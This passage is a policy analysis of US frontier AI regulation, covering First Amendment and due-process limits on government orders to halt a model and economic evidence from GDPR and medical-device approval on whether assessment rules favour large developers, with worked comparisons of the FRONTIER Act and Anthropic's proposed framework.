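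The grounds for stopping a model also affect how closely a court would examine the decision. If officials restrict a model because of the content of its output, the government must usually show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If they regulate what the software does, regardless of the ideas in its output, the government only has to show that the restriction is substantially related to an important interest. An order based on a finding that a model can break into hospital networks would have a better chance of being upheld than a ban on instructions for making pathogens, because the order is more about what the model does, while the ban looks like a restriction on content.

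The government can sometimes win under the stricter test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even when the help was training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on models that help people make biological weapons. They are less confident that it could support limits aimed at loss of control, a risk that a court may find too speculative.

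Other lawyers are more cautious. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models with published weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. These protections also limit arbitrary decisions, so Congress would have good reason to include them even if courts ruled that weights were not speech.

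### Speed and protection from abuse

The Constitution does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize rotten poultry from a warehouse before hearing the owner's objections, because waiting might have endangered the public. An AI model that is attacking hospitals would be at least as urgent, but a disputed test result two weeks before launch is less urgent because there is time to hear both sides.

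How quickly officials must act also depends on whether they can undo the release. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline the same day it received the letter, but nobody can recall published weights, so an order to block their release would have to come before publication. Yet the administration left models with published weights out of its framework.

Officials who can act quickly and in secret may use that power against companies they dislike. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026 over whether to designate the company a supply chain risk. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June letter came from safety concerns or from hostility to the company. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to one political party but not the other, or holding back a model when the president's family has invested in a rival developer.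 It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under a secret framework.

Requiring a judge's approval first gives more protection against this, but it causes delay and makes the release of a dangerous model more likely. A compromise would let the Commerce Secretary stop a release for about ten days on preliminary evidence, after which the government would have to persuade a judge to extend the order. At $20 million a day, a mistaken ten-day order would cost users $200 million, compared with $900 million for a full 45 days. The judge could give weight to the agency's technical findings, but would also have to consider the harm on both sides and whether comparable models were still available. An official who wanted to punish one company would then have to explain why its competitors could keep selling similar models.

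## Whether assessment rules protect established companies

A rule can favor some companies even if no official intends it to. If an assessment costs every developer about the same, the largest can afford it most easily. An established company, or incumbent, might then welcome a rule it would otherwise resist, because the rule would burden its competitors more.

### Fixed costs and rivals' costs

Suppose that assessments cost a developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. The cost is

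- 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million;
- 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion.

Relative to revenue, the burden on the smaller company is 40 times as heavy.

The $10 million is hypothetical, and real costs depend on how thorough the assessment is. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consulting firms estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI products would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year. Testing frontier models is more expensive, since even a fifth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget is about £13 million a year. So $10 million is a plausible guess for thorough outside testing, excluding the costs of the developer's own staff and any delay.

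The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, particularly to keep newcomers out. A few companies each have a lot to gain from such a rule, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth opposing. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as its rivals' costs rise enough.

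A developer with $20 billion in revenue would not need much protection from rivals to profit from an assessment rule. Suppose it keeps half of any extra sales as profit. A rule that costs it $10 million would then pay for itself by stopping $20 million in sales, or 0.1% of its revenue, from going to rivals.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules attract odd coalitions. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked them because legal shops had to close. In the AI debate, safety groups would be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers. But a Sunday ban could both reduce drinking and enrich bootleggers, so who profits from an assessment rule does not settle whether it makes people safer.

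Lyons applies this reasoning to government approval of AI models, and argues that incumbents such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the pre-release costs more easily than start-ups can, and that uniform licensing requirements leave developers fewer ways to compete. Lyons does not estimate these costs.

Established companies' behavior only partly fits the theory that assessment rules protect them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047, although it would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If they had expected the bill to protect them from competitors, they would have had a reason to support it. They may have thought it would cost them more than the protection was worth.

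### Evidence from European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies collect and share personal data. Economists have closely studied its effects on competition because it changed the rules for many companies on a known date.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used through 2018 for services such as advertising and measuring visits, as seen by a visitor who appeared to be in France. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase.

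Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of the year, though the market for advertising services was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The rebound is hard to interpret. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore the law. Use of such suppliers had also been growing for years, and there was no clean comparison group of unaffected sites.

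The study suggests that a rule can help large companies by making customers more likely to choose them. A website that feared a fine had reason to choose a well-known supplier, even if a small one complied just as carefully.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported much larger effects. The study examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell by nearly as much, so the law also discouraged apps that people would have wanted.

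Privacy researchers disputed the explanation in a response from the University of Oxford (2022). Google had begun a large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple's store, which already removed old apps regularly, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies but, according to the response, missed the purge.

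The objection makes the one-third figure unreliable as a measure of the law's effect, but it does not account for the results of a survey of 650 German app developers that Janßen and colleagues conducted in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect. Its results support a real loss of products, but one smaller than a third.

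### Evidence from medical devices

Medical devices are a closer comparison for approval regulation, because US companies need the Food and Drug Administration's permission to sell the riskiest ones. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of device with the next one. An earlier version of the study covered 1977 to 2007.

The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the followers, which implies an average wait of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Stern estimated that the extra delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

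Small companies were less likely to be pioneers. The Smith School of Business reports that, in an earlier version of the work, the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This fits the idea that long waits deter companies with little money, though small companies may also have held back for other reasons.

The most useful finding for AI is that approval became meaningfully faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines, while the technology's novelty made little difference to the wait. Much of the burden on pioneers therefore seems to have come from not knowing what officials wanted.

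Parker Rogers, another economist, studied what happened when the agency relaxed its rules for particular types of device. A research brief from the Cato Institute summarizes the results, which compare those devices with similar ones whose rules did not change:

| | From strict to moderate testing | From moderate testing to none |
|---|---|---|
| New companies entering | Tenfold increase | 200% increase |
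| Established companies entering | Fourfold increase | No effect |
| Patent filings | 200% increase | 50% increase |
| Harm to patients | Some types of harm increased | Reported harm fell |

Rogers attributes the fall in harm to companies' greater fear of lawsuits once they no longer had to meet the testing requirements. Safety improved most at large companies, while small ones could use bankruptcy to escape part of their liability.

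These effects are large, but the agency chose which devices to deregulate after years of experience with them, and presumably picked types whose risks it thought it understood. The results are therefore better evidence about keeping strict rules too long than about whether to test a new technology.

Testing can also help newcomers by giving customers a reason to trust them. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, which compares European and US device rules, estimates that the risk would shut down the market without the information from regulatory testing. It finds US policy close to the best available, and estimates that Europe would gain from more testing before sale. A hospital that has never heard of an AI developer might likewise buy its model if a credible assessor had examined it.

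### What carries over to AI

Many app developers are individuals or small firms. Frontier developers already need enormous sums before they write a compliance document. Suppose that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs

69 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

A $10 million assessment would add about 7% to that bill and a smaller percentage to the full cost of the model, which includes staff, data and failed experiments. Most companies that cannot afford to enter this market could not afford the computing even without an assessment.

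Losing one of the few companies that can afford to develop frontier models would matter more, however. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. If assessment rules deterred one of five equal companies and left four equal ones, this measure would rise by 25%, from 0.20 (5 × 0.2²) to 0.25 (4 × 0.25²).

Delay could easily cost a newcomer more than the assessment itself. A developer that spends $4 billion over three years spends about $164 million every 45 days. Much of that money would still go to useful work during a review, such as training the next model. But a start-up with one product has to fund its spending while it waits, whereas an incumbent can keep selling its existing models.

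### Three developers under two sets of thresholds

The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said in an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

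- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor and register with the government. To be in this tier, it must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
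- A very large developer must also retain a licensed assessor. The thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, again over three years.

Anthropic's June framework has a single tier. It covers companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

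Alder, Birch and Cedar are three hypothetical developers. Alder has trained a model using 3.6 × 10^25 operations and earns $600 million a year from AI. Birch and Cedar have each trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. Over the past three years, Birch took in $300 million and spent $4 billion on AI, while Cedar took in $20 billion and spent $30 billion. These amounts were spread evenly over the period.

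| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | All duties, because of its revenue | No duties |
| Birch | All duties, because of its spending | Safety framework, yearly audit and registration |
| Cedar | All duties | All duties, including a licensed assessor |

Under Anthropic's framework, a $10 million assessment would equal 1.7% of Alder's annual revenue, 10% of Birch's and 0.15% of Cedar's. For a young developer such as Birch, spending is a better guide than revenue to what it can afford. Birch spends about $1.3 billion a year, so the assessment would add less than 1%.

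The FRONTIER Act puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies, while a simple theory of regulatory capture would predict the opposite. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover smaller rivals that the Act does not. That could benefit Anthropic commercially, but it also makes sense as a safety measure because training is quickly becoming more efficient.

Under the Act, a company enters a higher tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending threshold. One that spent $30 billion but earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, whereas Anthropic's framework would cover it fully. A company close to a threshold also has a reason to stay below it. French labor law adds many duties when a company reaches 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in a 2016 study that unusually many French companies stop just short of that number.

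According to Biometric Update, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a simpler rule that requires every developer above a compute threshold to take part in government testing. With the threshold at 10^26, Birch would face the same test as Cedar.

### When a small company builds a dangerous model

A small company can afford less regulation than a large one, but a pathogen designed with its model would be just as deadly. If Alder's model turned out to be unusually good at helping people make biological weapons, the FRONTIER Act would not require Alder to test for this or report it. The Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order either, because that power covers only models above 10^26 operations.

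If Birch built the dangerous model, the Secretary could stop it but might not find out in time. Birch's yearly audit would check only whether Birch had followed its own safety framework. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model, but only at a very large developer.

These gaps will probably grow. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using

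10^26 ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10^25

operations. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years but only permits increases. Anthropic's framework calls for a yearly review of who is covered and says that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

A capability threshold would cover Alder, but someone has to test a model to learn its capabilities. A short government screening test, free to the developer, would solve much of this problem. Only models with worrying results would then need the full assessment.

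The Act may also cover some small companies by accident. The threshold counts both the original training run and later training, so a start-up that spent $50,000 adapting a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might qualify as a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

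### Smaller laboratories and the secret framework

Some smaller developers already think that federal policy puts them at a disadvantage. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies were present when the White House presented its voluntary testing framework in early August. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but according to one of Nolan's sources, who knew what was said at the presentation, officials did not clearly define either term.

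In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) found that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. In a letter to Trump on September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret, but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public.

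Stern's findings support the complaint. If published guidelines shorten approval times, a company that cannot read the guidelines should expect a longer wait. A newcomer submitting its first model cannot work out what officials want the way an incumbent can after several reviews.

The review itself may also be harder on a small company. Nolan cites a report that developers' employees would have limited access to a model during the review. A company with several advanced models could keep working with another, while a start-up might lose its best research tool for up to 30 days.

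There is still little evidence of actual harm. The complaints are about what the framework could do to the market, and they include no example of a company that lost customers or failed to launch a model because of it. Secrecy also makes such harm hard to document, since a small developer that does not know the standard cannot easily show that officials applied it unfairly.

### Models with published weights

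Nolan reports two opposite views of how excluding open-weight models (those with published weights) from the framework would affect competition. The exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. It could also hurt them if customers came to prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval, much as websites turned to well-known suppliers after the GDPR.

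Open-weight models make it easier to enter the market because a start-up can download a capable model and adapt it for a small fraction of what the original training cost. In an open letter that Microsoft published, technology companies argued that open weights give start-ups, established businesses and universities access to the AI economy. The companies conceded that these models carry risks because people can modify them after release, according to the National CIO Review's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*. They also said that relying on a few proprietary systems has security risks.

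The letter also defended distillation, which means training new models on the answers of existing ones. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found this surprising and noted that Anthropic had not signed. Both sides have commercial interests. Microsoft rents out computing power and gains when more companies have models to run on it, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that a competitor could distill.

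The main argument for treating open weights more strictly is that nobody can recall them after release. That permanence also helps start-ups, because no supplier can later raise the price or withdraw the model. Congress cannot remove the danger of permanent release without also removing some of this benefit.

Testing before a model's weights are released is therefore easier to justify than testing before an ordinary launch. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, so the developer must publish a new report no later than the release, including the results of any risk assessment carried out under its framework, but does not need anyone's permission. A stricter law could require an outside test before such a release for models near the frontier and exempt older or weaker ones.

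Foreign developers limit what any US rule can achieve. Nolan points out that the models that most worry US officials include open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The FRONTIER Act formally covers developers in foreign commerce, but a fine would have little effect on a company with no assets in the United States. If the law delayed only American open-weight models, start-ups would have more reason to build on Chinese ones.

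The government can still test a foreign model once its weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and publish what it finds. It could also bar federal agencies and their contractors from using a dangerous model, or require American hosting companies to stop distributing it. These measures would reduce casual use but would not stop a determined attacker, who could download a copy elsewhere.

### Comparing the effects on entry

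The four main approaches to regulation would probably affect newcomers as follows. The ratings are judgments based partly on other industries, since no country has tried all four on frontier models.

| Approach | Main burden on a newcomer | Likely effect on entry |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Waiting to sell its only product | Largest, especially if the criteria are secret |
| Private assessment | Fees, and finding an assessor with time to spare | Moderate, or small if the law exempts young companies |
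| Disclosure | Staff time to write and update documents | Small |
| Liability | Legal costs, and insurance if the law requires it | Small, but weak as a deterrent for companies with few assets |

Liability looks best for entry in Rogers's study, where moving from testing to lawsuits brought in new companies. But liability is easy on small companies partly because they can escape it through bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance would prevent that and raise the cost of entry, because insurers are likely to charge more to developers with no safety record.

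Private assessment could become a serious barrier if assessors remain scarce. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies already in the top tier would have up to a year to hire an assessor once one was available. A company that grew into the tier later would have only 90 days, even if the earlier companies had already hired every qualified assessor. Established large developers would also get a year to write their safety frameworks, while later ones would get 90 days.

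Legislators could reduce these effects without giving up assessments:

- **Publish the criteria.** Developers need to know which abilities officials test for, what results would worry them and how to respond to a bad result.
- **Give newcomers the same time to comply as incumbents had.** The government should also have to finish every review within the same number of days, and publish the average wait for large and small developers.
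- **Subsidize testing.** If Birch and Cedar each needed a $10 million assessment and shared the $20 million bill in proportion to revenue, Birch would pay about $0.3 million and Cedar $19.7 million. Cedar's share would still be only 0.3% of its annual revenue.
- **Scale the penalties.** The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines can reach $1 million per violation per day for every developer. A fine of that size would be more than three times Birch's daily revenue but about 5% of Cedar's. Anthropic's framework would instead scale penalties with global revenue.
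- **Review the thresholds every year, and allow changes in both directions.** An official could then exempt companies whose models had become ordinary and cover a small developer whose model had become dangerous.

Subsidies and longer deadlines should not let a company release a dangerous model untested. If Birch planned to publish the weights of a model with worrying biological abilities, it should have to wait until the model had been tested, even if the government paid for the test.
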